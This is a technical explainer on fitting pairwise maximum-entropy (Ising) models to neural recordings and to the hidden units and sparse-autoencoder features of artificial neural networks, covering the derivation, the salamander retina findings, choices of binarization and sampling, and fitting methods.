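# Maximum-entropy models of neural populations applied to the hidden units of artificial neural networks

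## What maximum-entropy models of neural populations are

A maximum-entropy model of a neural population is a probability distribution over the joint states of many neurons. It reproduces a chosen set of measured averages, usually how often each neuron is active and how often each pair is active together, and is otherwise as random as possible. Neuroscientists took up such models in the early 2000s, when electrode arrays began to record tens of neurons at once, and have since fitted them to retinas, visual cortex and neurons grown in a dish. Artificial neural networks also consist of many simple units with too many joint states to tabulate, and a few researchers have begun to fit the same models to them. In both settings, the models are attractive because, if pairwise interactions explain nearly all of the joint activity, a few thousand numbers can describe a hundred units that would otherwise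 need more numbers than any experiment could supply.

### The table nobody can fill in

When each of N units is either on or off at a given moment, the list of their states, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_N)$, is called a pattern. Each added unit doubles the number of possible patterns, so N units have $2^N$, which is 1,024 for ten units and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. A complete statistical description of the population would list the probability of every pattern.

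An experimenter can more or less fill in the table for ten neurons. In *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons*, Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2009) cut about an hour of recording from a retina into 189,950 short windows with one pattern each. Eighteen neurons already have more possible patterns than that, and because neighbouring windows resemble each other, the recording was equivalent to only about 70,000 independent samples. They put the practical limit at around ten cells. Artificial networks are much easier to record from, since a researcher can run them on as many inputs as the computing budget permits, but even a trillion inputs would supply, on average, only about one observation per pattern for forty units.

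So any usable description has to be simpler than the table. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024), a long review of the field, presents maximum entropy as a way to make the choice of simplification explicit.

### From averages to the pairwise model

Averages are far easier to measure than the table. N units have N means and $N(N-1)/2$ pair averages, which makes 55 numbers for ten units and 5,050 for a hundred, and every recorded pattern contributes to every one of them. The trouble is that infinitely many distributions share the same averages. The maximum-entropy principle, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes put forward as a general rule of inference in the 1950s, selects the one with the largest entropy,

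$$S[P] = -\sum_s P(s)\,\ln P(s).$$

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about the pattern before seeing it. A distribution with less entropy than the averages allow would contain a further regularity that nobody had measured.

The form of the answer follows from a short calculation. Call the measured mean of unit i $m_i$ and the measured average of the product $s_i s_j$ $c_{ij}$. The standard method for maximising under constraints attaches to each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a number whose value the constraint will later determine, and looks for the point at which the combined expression stops changing:

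$$L = S[P] + \lambda_0\Big(\sum_s P(s) - 1\Big) + \sum_i h_i\Big(\sum_s P(s)s_i - m_i\Big) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\Big(\sum_s P(s)s_i s_j - c_{ij}\Big).$$

The first multiplier, $\lambda_0$, makes the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating with respect to the probability of a single pattern, and setting the result to zero, gives

$$-\ln P(s) - 1 + \lambda_0 + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j = 0,$$

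and solving for $P(s)$ gives the pairwise model:

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j\Big).$$

The maximum is unique because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities and the constraints are linear. If the calculation included only the means, the formula would have no J terms and would split into a product of N factors, one for each unit, which is the independent model.

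The number $h_i$ is the field of unit i, and $J_{ij}$ is the coupling between units i and j. Suppose "on" is coded as 1 and "off" as 0. If every other unit keeps its state, the logarithm of the odds that unit i is on equals $h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} s_j$. The field is therefore the log-odds when all other units are off, and each active unit j adds $J_{ij}$ to it. Z is the sum of the exponential over all $2^N$ patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add to one. The number of terms in this sum doubles with each added unit, so it becomes impractical to compute for large populations. *Emergence of criticality in models of real neurons* (2026) puts the usual reach of these models at about a hundred neurons for this reason, even when random sampling replaces the full sum.

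Suppose each of two units is on for 10% of inputs and both are on together for 2%, where independence would give 1%. Their correlation coefficient is only 0.11. The coupling is $\ln(0.02 \times 0.82 / 0.08^2) \approx 0.94$, so the odds of one unit being on are about 2.6 times higher when the other is on than when it is off. The field of each unit is about −2.3, negative because each unit is usually off.

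Published numbers need some care because papers use different conventions for the same distribution. Many code the states as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which divides every coupling by four and also shifts the fields. The sign of the couplings can differ too. A positive coupling favours joint activity in the formula above and in *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025), but Meshulam and Bialek put a minus sign in front of the whole exponent, so their positive couplings discourage it.

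### What the formula does not assume

The pairwise model has the same form as the Ising model in physics, which describes a magnet as a collection of atoms that each point up or down and interact in pairs. Tkačik and colleagues emphasise that the construction derives this form from the data, without assuming that neurons are like magnets. Maximising entropy gives the Ising form whenever the constraints are the means and pairwise correlations of binary variables, whatever those variables represent. The model also doesn't imply that the network is in thermal equilibrium, or that it moves from pattern to pattern as a magnet would.

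Meshulam and Bialek see "no reason to think" that couplings correspond to genuine connections between cells. A coupling is symmetric by construction, $J_{ij} = J_{ji}$, because it accounts for activity at a single moment, while a synapse runs from one cell to another. A coupling describes the dependence between two units that remains after accounting for the other recorded units. If two units never influence each other but both tend to follow a third, they will be correlated, and a fit that includes the third unit can set their coupling near zero. If the third unit is missing from the recording, the fit assigns the dependence to the pair's coupling.

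Shalizi raises a more basic objection to the maximum-entropy principle in the notebook *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006). He accepts it as a useful shortcut in statistical mechanics but rejects it as a general rule of inference. He argues that nothing in logic or probability theory requires a model to match averages, and that someone who has all the individual observations but keeps only a few averages has assumed that the rest of the data can be thrown away. This seems right, and it applies to neural recordings, where the researcher has every observed pattern. It matters less here than it might, because researchers test this assumption. They suppose that means and pairwise statistics are sufficient, then check how much of the remaining structure the model gets right. The fit also doesn't depend on accepting arguments from entropy since, as Shalizi notes, the parameters that match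 the averages are the maximum-likelihood parameters for a distribution of this exponential form.

### How much of the dependence lies in pairs

To say whether pairs are sufficient one needs a measure of all the dependence in the population, and then of the part that pairs explain. Schneidman, Still and colleagues, in *Network information and connected correlations*, supplied both. Let $S_k$ be the entropy of the maximum-entropy model that matches every statistic involving up to k units. $S_1$ is then the entropy the units would have if they were independent, $S_2$ is the entropy of the pairwise model, and $S_N$ is the true entropy, since matching the statistics of all N units together fixes the whole table. Each further set of constraints can only lower the entropy or leave it alone:

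$$S_1 \ge S_2 \ge \dots \ge S_N.$$

The full drop, $I_N = S_1 - S_N$, is the multi-information. It measures all dependence among the units and is zero only when they are independent. The first step of the drop, $I_2 = S_1 - S_2$, is the contribution from pairs. The ratio $I_2/I_N$ is the share of the dependence that the pairwise model captures, and *Pairwise Network Information and Nonlinear Correlations* (2016) gives its bounds as 0 and 1. The rest of the drop, $S_2 - S_N$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distribution from the pairwise model, which measures how poorly the model approximates the true distribution.

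Calculating $I_2$ requires fitting the pairwise model to the population as a whole. Adding up the mutual information of all the pairs generally doesn't give $I_2$, because part of the information that units 1 and 2 share may also be shared by units 2 and 3.

Logical functions of two random bits illustrate what the ratio $I_2/I_N$ can detect. Schneidman, Still and colleagues worked through the case where a third unit is the exclusive-or of the other two, so it is on when exactly one of them is on. Any two of the three units are independent, so pair statistics reveal none of the dependence, yet the three together have a multi-information of one bit. The ratio is zero, and all of the dependence is a higher-order interaction, a term in the log-probability that involves three or more units and does not reduce to pairs. If the third unit is instead the logical AND of the other two, the multi-information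 is 0.81 bits and pairs capture all of it, although the output depends on both inputs at once. The pair statistics show that the third unit is never on when either input is off, and together with the means this leaves only one possible joint distribution. A unit that combines others is therefore not in itself evidence against a pairwise model.

### The salamander retina

*Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006) made these models popular. Schneidman, Berry and colleagues placed isolated salamander retinas on an electrode array and played them movies of natural scenes. The main recording covers 40 ganglion cells, the neurons that carry the retina's output to the brain. The researchers divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and counted a cell as on if it fired at least once in a window. The cells fired between 0.3 and 4.5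 times a second, so even the most active cell was off in more than 90% of windows.

Pairs of cells looked nearly independent, with 90 percent of the correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. But the assumption of independence failed badly for the whole population. Ten of the 40 cells fired in the same window several times a minute, while the independent model predicted that this would happen once every three weeks. Within one group of ten cells, a particular pattern with five cells on occurred about once a minute, while the model predicted it once every three years. The model also overestimated how often some patterns would occur. It predicted one pattern every three seconds, but that pattern appeared only three times in an hour.

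Schneidman, Berry and colleagues then fitted the pairwise model to 250 different groups of ten cells. Groups of ten are small enough to sample the full table directly, so they could compare the model with it. Each model, with its 55 parameters, predicted the rates of common patterns to better than 10%, and $I_2/I_N$ was about 90%. Distinguishing the pairwise model from the data would typically have taken thousands of independent samples, roughly a hundred times as many as for the independent model. $I_2/I_N$ was similar with other movies, other window lengths and guinea pig retinas, and it exceeded 95% in groups of ten cultured cortical neurons.

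Weak correlations between pairs can produce strong departures from independence mostly because there are so many pairs. The number of pairs grows as $N^2$, so the small influences that each cell receives from the others add up, and in the retina the fitted couplings showed no sign of shrinking as the groups got larger. In the invented pair from earlier, each unit has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the two share 0.007 bits. Ten such units have 45 pairs. If the shared information adds up across pairs, as it does approximately when correlations are weak, the multi-information is 0.33 bits, compared with an independent entropy of 4.7 bits. At about 130 units it would equal the independent entropy and leave no variability. That cannot happen in a population that keeps changing its state, so the approximation must break down earlier, but independence stops being a sensible description long before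 then. For the real retina, the same extrapolation reached its limit at about 200 cells.

The fitted couplings can also differ widely from the correlations. In one trio of cells, A and B had a correlation of 0.11, high for this data set, but a coupling of −0.02, and both were strongly coupled to C. In another, A and B had a clearly positive coupling of 0.13 but almost no correlation, because their couplings to the third cell had opposite signs and cancelled the effect of the direct coupling. About 40% of all trios contained conflicting couplings of this kind.

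Schneidman, Berry and colleagues tested whether the correlations could arise without interactions between cells, simply because the cells respond to the same movie. Their alternative model gave each cell its own firing rate at every moment of the movie, with no other dependence between cells. It captured less of the multi-information than the pairwise model in 232 of the 250 groups, despite having around 10,000 parameters to the pairwise model's 55. It did worst on the most strongly correlated groups, where the pairwise model did best.

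These results come from small groups of biological neurons, and a high share at ten cells does not guarantee a high share at a hundred. Meshulam and Bialek report that with all 40 cells, the pairwise model was already off by a few percent on how often the whole population is silent, a small error but far outside the measurement uncertainty. Some models add a term for the number of active units, as in *Maximum entropy models of neuronal populations at and off criticality* (2025). The original study attributed the pairwise model's success to short windows, rare spikes and weak but widespread correlations. An artificial network need not have any of these properties.

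### Hidden units and layers

An artificial neural network computes a series of layers, each a list of numbers calculated from the list before it. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. In the simplest, feed-forward design, each number is a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, shifted by a threshold and passed through a fixed nonlinear function. Training sets the weights. Language models have a more elaborate structure, but they also produce an intermediate list of numbers at each layer for every token, which is a word or word fragment.

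A hidden unit is one coordinate of such a list, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input. Hidden units take the place of the retina's neurons, and inputs (images, or positions in a text) take the place of the 20-millisecond windows. The correspondence is inexact. An activation is usually a continuous number, so the researcher has to convert it to on or off to match the presence or absence of a spike. Also, the units within a layer of a feed-forward network are not connected to each other, so a coupling between two of them cannot represent a direct connection.

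### Sparse autoencoders

Individual hidden units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward objects to interpret. Many researchers therefore work with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller model trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give the usual definition. The encoder turns the list of activations x into a longer list $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The decoder multiplies z by a dictionary D of unit-length directions, and training minimises

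$$\lVert x - zD \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty R that keeps most entries of z at zero. An SAE feature is one direction in D together with its activation $z_i$. The SAEs in that study had dictionaries eight or sixteen times as large as the layer they rewrote, with sparsity settings of 64, 128 and 256.

In one respect, features suit the pairwise model better than raw hidden units do, because a feature has a natural boundary between off and on at zero. Bhalla and colleagues used that boundary to fit a pairwise model to SAE features from the language model Llama3.1-8B. This is one of the few direct maximum-entropy fits to an artificial network.

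### What one would want to know

Pairwise correlations were nearly enough to describe the joint activity of ten retinal cells, but they may not be enough for a network's hidden units. The exclusive-or example shows that they can fail. Training rewards a network for useful computations, and these may make its units depend on one another in groups of three or more.

A maximum-entropy model describes the patterns that occurred, and those depend on the input distribution, which is the collection of images or texts used to record the activations. In the retina, the shares were similar for several movies, but a coupling fitted to a language model's activations on source code might have little to do with its activations on poetry.

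The last, practical question is whether the couplings pick out useful units of analysis, the objects an interpreter treats as one thing to explain. A single hidden unit or SAE feature may be the wrong size. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a concept with a continuous shape, such as temperature or colour, is often spread over several features that make little sense individually. They use strong couplings, positive or negative, to decide which features belong together.

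## Turning activations into on/off patterns

Fitting a pairwise model requires a table of 1s and 0s with one row for each sample and one column for each unit. For neurons, each row is a short time window, and a 1 means that the neuron spiked in that window. An artificial network has no spikes, so the researcher has to decide what counts as "on" and what counts as a sample. Both decisions affect the averages the model has to match, and therefore the couplings.

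### Where to put the threshold

The obvious threshold for a ReLU unit is zero, because a unit that outputs zero contributes nothing to the next layer. The same applies to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features.

Even for SAE features, zero is an imperfect cutoff between on and off. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) built synthetic activations from a known number of features and decomposed them with sparse coding, the older technique behind SAEs. Counting the nonzero coefficients overestimated how many features were active, presumably because the method gives small values to some features that aren't there. When Bhalla and colleagues counted the features that represent a concept, they guarded against this by ignoring the lowest tenth of each feature's nonzero activations, but their pairwise fit treated every nonzero activation as on.

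Many language models use smoother functions than ReLU. GELU resembles ReLU for large inputs but dips to about −0.17 for moderately negative ones. Activations of 0.01 and −0.01 have almost the same effect on the next layer, yet a threshold at zero labels one "on" and the other "off". SwiGLU multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth function. The product can be large and negative, so a threshold at zero would label some of the unit's strongest responses "off".

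The residual stream is even harder to binarize. It is the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, reads from and adds to. No nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time, so one could rotate all the axes, adjust the weights that read and write the stream, and get nearly the same computation with different on/off patterns. Binarizing these coordinates makes little sense without separate evidence that the axes are meaningful, which is one reason to work with SAE features.

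If activations have no natural threshold, one can use a percentile. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, fitted pairwise models to attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each token, a head distributes weights that add up to one over the tokens it can draw on. Xu took the largest weight as the head's activation and counted the head as on if this exceeded the head's median over 2,000 texts. Every head is then on for half of the texts, so differences in how often heads are active cannot influence the couplings. But the same weight may count as on in one collection of texts and off in another. Xu also notes that a median split removes the nearly always-on units whose influence the couplings are supposed to discount. That may be why, in two of the three language models, simple mutual information between heads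 agreed with a separate classification of the heads about twice as well as the couplings did.

The choice of cut can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose two ReLU units have these activations on 100 inputs:

| Unit A | Unit B | Number of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 28 |

With the cut at 0, each unit is on for 40 inputs and both are on for 8, where independence would give 16. The correlation is $(0.08 - 0.16)/(0.4 \times 0.6) \approx -0.33$, and the coupling is about −1.5. With the cut at 1, each unit is on for 10 inputs and both are still on for 8, where independence would give 1. The correlation is then $(0.08 - 0.01)/(0.1 \times 0.9) \approx 0.78$, and the coupling is about +5.2. When one unit is weakly active, the other is silent, but when one is strongly active, the other usually is too. A single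 cut can show only one of these relations, so it is worth repeating a fit at several thresholds before interpreting the sign of a coupling.

### What on/off patterns leave out

Converting activations to on/off patterns most obviously discards their magnitude. When Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama3.1-8B prompts containing different years, the activations of individual SAE features rose and fell smoothly over limited ranges of years, and some peaked once every ten years. A binary pattern shows only whether a year falls inside each feature's range. Where ranges overlap, the combination of active features helps narrow down the year, but the shape of each response curve is lost.

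Binarizing also erases any nonlinearity that involves a single unit. Safaai and Sabatini (2026), in *Feature leakage and the identifiability of direct-dependency entropy models of neural activity*, point out that $x^n = x$ when x can only be 0 or 1. Any function of such a variable is a straight line through two points:

$$f(x) = f(0) + [f(1) - f(0)]\,x.$$

The binary data look the same whether a later unit responds linearly to an activation, responds to its square, or stops responding above some level.

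Part of an interaction between units can disappear as well. Safaai and Sabatini simulated an output that depended only on products of its inputs, then fitted a maximum-entropy model of the output that gave each input a separate weight and included no products. With Gaussian inputs this model captured almost none of the recoverable information, however correlated the inputs were. With binary inputs, its share grew with the correlation and reached about 84% at the highest setting, 0.9. The explanation is a short identity. Let unit i be on with probability $p_i$, and let $\delta_i = x_i - p_i$ be its deviation from the mean. Then

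$$\mathrm{Cov}(\delta_i\delta_j,\ \delta_i) = (1 - 2p_i)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j).$$

The left side measures how closely the product of two units tracks one of the units alone. It is zero for Gaussian variables, but for rarely active binary units it nearly equals the covariance between the two units. A good pairwise fit to sparse patterns is therefore weaker evidence against three-unit interactions than it appears. The factor $1 - 2p_i$ is zero when a unit is on half the time, so splitting each unit's activations at their median removes this particular effect.

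### What counts as one sample

In a network that classifies images, the natural sample is often one image. But a convolutional network applies the same weights at many locations, so each unit type, or channel, has a grid of activations for every image. The researcher can treat every location as a sample, or take each channel's maximum over the image and keep one sample per image. This choice can change the sign of a correlation. A channel for sky and a channel for grass may be positively correlated across images, since outdoor photographs contain both, but negatively correlated across locations, since no single location is both sky and grass.

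For language models, the usual sample is a token, but a token's activations depend on the text before it, so tokens from one text are not independent samples. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured this dependence in two language models. A linear combination of the activations at the preceding 500 positions accounted for up to 80% of the variance of the activations at the current position. Five hundred vectors would account for some of that variance by chance, so the true dependence is probably weaker. Activations at nearby positions were also clearly correlated.

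This dependence reduces the effective number of samples. If the correlation between a feature's states t tokens apart is $\rho^t$, then n tokens determine its mean about as precisely as $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ independent samples would. For $\rho = 0.9$, a million tokens are equivalent to about 53,000 independent samples. No single correction works for a whole dictionary, because some features persist for longer than others. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents an SAE that learns a separate timescale for each feature. It is safer to treat each text as the independent unit, resampling whole texts to estimate errors and keeping all tokens of a text on the same side of any split between fitting and testing.

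Position in the text can also create correlations between features. Lubana and colleagues found that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows as a text goes on. Suppose two features are independent at every position, but both are on for 2% of tokens in the first half of each text and 10% in the second half. Pooling all the tokens gives them a correlation of about 0.03, which comes entirely from position. The marker that opens each text is an extreme case, because very few features are active there, as Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) found in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. Including these positions adds rows in which nearly everything is off, which pushes correlations between all features upwards.

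Xu took only one position from each text to avoid dependence between samples from the same text, but this made the data set small. The larger models in that study have 256 heads, so Xu had to estimate couplings for 32,640 pairs from only 2,000 samples.

### When the number of active features is fixed

Some SAEs create dependence between features by design. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest feature activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. If at least k activations were positive, exactly k features are on. When one feature is on, only k − 1 of the others can be, so each is less likely to be on.

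The size of this effect is easy to calculate if the n features are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any two leaves the joint distribution unchanged. Every feature then has the same variance v, and every pair the same covariance c. The number of active features never varies, so

$$0 = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i s_i\Big) = nv + n(n-1)c, \qquad \frac{c}{v} = -\frac{1}{n-1}.$$

The pair correlation is $-1/(n-1)$ whatever k is. That is −0.25 for five features and about −0.00003 for the 32,768 features in the smaller dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained.

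Such a correlation is too small to notice in a single pair, but it has a large effect across the whole population. If the features were independent and an average of 64 were on per input, the number of active features would have a standard deviation of about 8, whereas in a TopK SAE the standard deviation is zero because the number is fixed.

The couplings are also large. A distribution proportional to $\exp[-\lambda(\sum_i s_i - k)^2]$ penalises patterns with a number of active features other than $k$. Because $s_i^2 = s_i$, expanding the square gives a pairwise model with field $\lambda(2k-1)$ for every feature and coupling $-2\lambda$ for every pair. This model matches the TopK rule exactly only as $\lambda$ goes to infinity, so the coupling between two features can be unboundedly negative even when their correlation is only −0.00003.

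This also undermines the usual interpretation of a zero coupling. Bhalla and colleagues cite a theorem that two features have zero coupling exactly when they are independent given all the others. The theorem requires every pattern to have a positive probability, but in a full TopK code, the states of n − 1 features determine the last one. Fitting a small subset avoids the problem if the subset has no more than k features and enough features remain outside it to fill all k places, because the TopK rule then excludes none of the subset's patterns.

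Real features are not exchangeable, and the effect can be stronger for some of them. On a given kind of text, perhaps only 100 features have activations near the cutoff. If a fixed number of these are on each time, the average correlation among them is about −0.01. Lubana and colleagues also prove that if k is no larger than the number of dimensions in which the activations vary locally, an SAE with low reconstruction error must give different sets of active features to some neighbouring activations. Two features may then exclude each other because the SAE has switched between them, even though the language model's activations have hardly changed.

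BatchTopK SAEs let the number of active features vary between inputs. During training, Bussmann and colleagues keep the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, so k is only the average number kept per input. After training, they replace this selection with a single threshold, which they estimate by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches. The features active on an input then no longer depend on the rest of its batch, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. In one trained SAE, the number of active features per input ranged from one to more than 80.

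For exchangeable features, the same calculation gives the pair correlation for any variance of the number K of active features:

$$r = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}(K)}{nv} - 1\right).$$

With 32,768 features, of which an average of 64 are active per input with a standard deviation of 20, the average correlation r would be +0.00016. So a TopK and a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same layer can give average correlations of opposite sign simply because TopK fixes the number of active features on every input and BatchTopK lets it vary.

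### Keeping more than on and off

If two states are too few, the researcher can use several, such as silent, weak and strong. The corresponding maximum-entropy model is the Potts model, which has a separate parameter for each combination of levels in a pair:

$$P(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i(a_i) + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}(a_i, a_j)\Big).$$

For the two units in the table above, a model with silent, weak and strong levels could represent both the separation at weak activity and the coincidence at strong activity. The researcher still has to choose the cuts between levels, and the model treats the levels as unordered labels, without placing weak between silent and strong. It also has more free parameters. With $q$ levels and $N$ units there are $N(q-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}N(N-1)(q-1)^2$, so a hundred units require 5,050 parameters with two levels and 20,000 with three.

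A Gaussian model keeps the full magnitudes of the activations, so it needs no thresholds. It is the maximum-entropy distribution for continuous variables with given means and covariances. The precision matrix $\Omega$, the inverse of the covariance matrix, serves as the couplings. Under the Gaussian assumption, $\Omega_{ij} = 0$ exactly when units i and j are independent given all the others. The model suits the residual stream better than binary patterns do, because rotating the axes changes the entries of $\Omega$ but not the fitted distribution. But it assumes that means and covariances fully describe the data, so it cannot capture skewed activations or a concentration of values at zero, and SAE features have both. Bhalla and colleagues rejected the Gaussian model for SAE features because their activations are mostly zero, never negative and, in TopK SAEs, nonzero for only k features at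 a time. A precision matrix fitted to such data would give inconsistent estimates of which features are conditionally independent.

In the thresholded or dichotomized Gaussian model, as described in *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity* (2010), each neuron receives a Gaussian input correlated with the other neurons' inputs and is on when its input is positive. If two neurons' inputs have mean zero and correlation $\rho$, their on/off states have correlation $(2/\pi)\arcsin\rho$, so an input correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.33. Raising both thresholds until each neuron is on for only 5% of samples lowers the correlation further, to about 0.20. The model has about as many parameters as the pairwise model, and *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (2018), a review, recommends it for generating correlated responses because it is far easier to fit. Thresholding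 produces higher-order interactions that the pairwise model lacks, but the model's entropy is often close to the maximum.

For neurons, the Gaussian input is a hypothetical quantity that nobody records. In a network with ReLU units, it corresponds to the weighted sum that each unit computes before the ReLU, which the researcher can save. The researcher can then test whether those sums are jointly Gaussian before using the model.

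## Fitting the pairwise model and judging the fit

Once every sample is a row of 1s and 0s, we can compute the means $m_i$ and pair averages $c_{ij}$ by counting. Finding the fields and couplings that reproduce them is harder, because changing one coupling alters the model's predictions for many pairs. With two units, though, the calculation takes one line.

### A coupling by hand

Suppose two units are each on for 10% of inputs and both are on for 5%. Each is then on alone for 5%, and neither is on for the remaining 85%. When the states are 0 and 1, the fields cancel out of the following ratio and leave the coupling:

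$$J = \ln\frac{P(1,1)\,P(0,0)}{P(1,0)\,P(0,1)} = \ln\frac{0.05 \times 0.85}{0.05^2} = \ln 17 \approx 2.83.$$

Each field is $\ln(0.05/0.85) = -\ln 17$, so the odds that a unit is on are 1 to 17 when the other unit is off. The odds rise to 1 to 1 when the other unit is on.

If the states are +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, substituting $s = (\sigma + 1)/2$ turns $J s_i s_j$ into $\tfrac{J}{4}(\sigma_i\sigma_j + \sigma_i + \sigma_j + 1)$. The coupling becomes $J/4$, about 0.71, and the linear terms shift the fields, which become −0.71.

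Lynn, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exact minimax entropy models of large–scale neuronal activity* that the same formula works for larger groups if the couplings form a tree, meaning a network without loops. The formula generally gives wrong answers when applied to every pair in a group. Suppose units A and B each depend on a third unit C exactly as in the example above, with no other dependence between them. A and B are then both on for 2.8% of inputs, compared with 1% if they were independent, and the formula assigns them a coupling of 1.48. The correct value is zero, and finding it requires fitting all three units together.

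### Summing over every pattern

The standard approach is to maximise the likelihood. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017), in *Inverse statistical problems*, a review of fitting methods, write the average log-likelihood per sample as

$$L(h, J) = \sum_i h_i m_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} c_{ij} - \ln Z.$$

Its derivative with respect to each parameter is the measured average minus the model's average. Gradient ascent therefore repeats the update

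$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \eta\,(m_i - \langle s_i\rangle), \qquad J_{ij} \leftarrow J_{ij} + \eta\,(c_{ij} - \langle s_i s_j\rangle),$$

where angle brackets mean an average under the current model and η is a small step size. The updates stop when every average matches. L is concave, so there are no false peaks for the search to get stuck on.

In the three-unit example, a search that starts with all couplings at zero first raises the coupling between A and B, because the measured pair average is 0.028 and the model's is 0.01. As the couplings to C grow, they account for more of the joint activity of A and B. The model's pair average then exceeds the measured one, and later steps bring the A–B coupling back to zero. A fit that stops too early can therefore leave nonzero couplings between units that only share a common partner.

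Each update requires a sum over all $2^N$ patterns, which is about a million terms for 20 units and a billion for 30, and a fit may need thousands of updates. In *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024) did the full sum for up to 20 neurons, which is about the practical limit.

The fit can also fail on small groups, because the best value of a parameter may be infinite. If two units are never on together in the data, the likelihood keeps rising as their coupling goes to minus infinity. This would happen often with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. In a dictionary of 32,768 features with 64 active per token, the average feature is on for one token in 512, so two independent features with that rate would be on together once in 262,144 tokens on average. In a million tokens, that is about four times per pair, but roughly 2% of such pairs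 would never be on together, and their fitted couplings would be infinitely negative.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the likelihood, either $\gamma\sum|J_{ij}|$ or $\gamma\sum J_{ij}^2$. Both keep the couplings finite. The absolute-value penalty also sets many couplings to exactly zero, which makes the result easier to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues recommend choosing $\gamma$ by how well the model predicts data withheld from the fit. With either penalty, the model no longer matches the measured averages exactly.

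### Sampling instead of summing

For larger groups, the researcher can estimate the model's averages from random samples. A Gibbs sampler visits one unit at a time, computes its log-odds $h_i + \sum_j J_{ij}s_j$ from the current states of the others, and switches it on with the corresponding probability. After many visits, the patterns it produces follow the model's distribution. The parameter updates are the same as before, and the method is called Boltzmann machine learning.

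It is slow. To get reliable couplings for 40 and 100 simulated neurons, Roudi, Aurell and Hertz (2009), in *Statistical physics of pairwise probability models*, used 60,000 updates with 40,000 sampling steps for each. Much of this work is avoidable, because a small change in the parameters hardly changes the distribution. In *Faster solutions of the inverse pairwise Ising problem*, Broderick, Dudík and colleagues (2007) kept one batch of samples for many updates and reweighted each pattern by

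$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \Delta h_i\, s_i + \sum_{i<j}\Delta J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big),$$

where Δ is the change in a parameter since the batch was drawn. With between 30 and 200 updates per batch, they fitted the 40 salamander neurons within five minutes on a computing cluster, where the older procedure had needed days. Too many updates per batch spoil the estimate.

Their stopping rule is worth copying because it avoids fitting noise. They split the recording in half, measured how much the pair covariances differed between the halves, and stopped fitting once the model's error in the covariances was no larger than that difference.

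Rare activity is a problem here too. Broderick and colleagues noticed that if a neuron never fires in a batch of samples, reweighting the samples cannot make it fire, so they sometimes mixed in a small contribution from the real data. The problem is worse for SAE features. In a batch of 100,000 patterns, the average feature would be active about 200 times, but two such features that fire independently would be active together only 0.4 times on average, so most updates to the couplings would be noise.

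A sampler can also get stuck. For example, if 100 units have a coupling of 0.06 between every pair and a field of −2.97 on every unit, each unit is on exactly half the time. The most likely numbers of active units are 6 and 94, and having 50 active is about 200,000 times less likely than either. A sampler that changes one unit at a time has to pass through 50 to get from one to the other. If it starts with most units off, it will probably stay there and give a mean near 7% instead of 50%, and the next update will then change fields that were already right. *Pairwise maximum-entropy models and their Glauber dynamics* (2016) is about this kind of bistability and how to remove it with inhibition. Running several samplers from very different starting patterns is a way to check for the problem that takes little compute.

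These methods can fit pairwise models to about a hundred units. In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) built maximum-entropy models of up to 120 salamander neurons.

Some approximate methods also skip the sampling. The simplest sets each coupling, in the +1/−1 convention, to minus the corresponding entry of the inverse covariance matrix, which treats the binary data much as a Gaussian model would. In simulations by Roudi, Aurell and Hertz, the resulting couplings agreed reasonably with those from long Boltzmann runs only for 40 neurons and very short time windows. Two corrected versions remained accurate for 100 neurons.

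### One regression per unit

Pseudo-likelihood avoids both the sum over patterns and the sampling. Under the pairwise model, the probability that one unit is on, given all the others, is

$$P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{others}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-h_i - \sum_{j\ne i} J_{ij}s_j\big)},$$

which does not contain Z. It is also the formula for logistic regression, with unit i as the outcome and the other units as predictors. The intercept is the field and the coefficients are the couplings. N units therefore require N separate regressions, and any statistics package can run them.

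The regressions estimate each coupling twice, once for each unit in the pair, and noise makes the two estimates differ. Researchers usually average them. If the data come from a pairwise model, the estimates approach the correct values as the number of samples grows.

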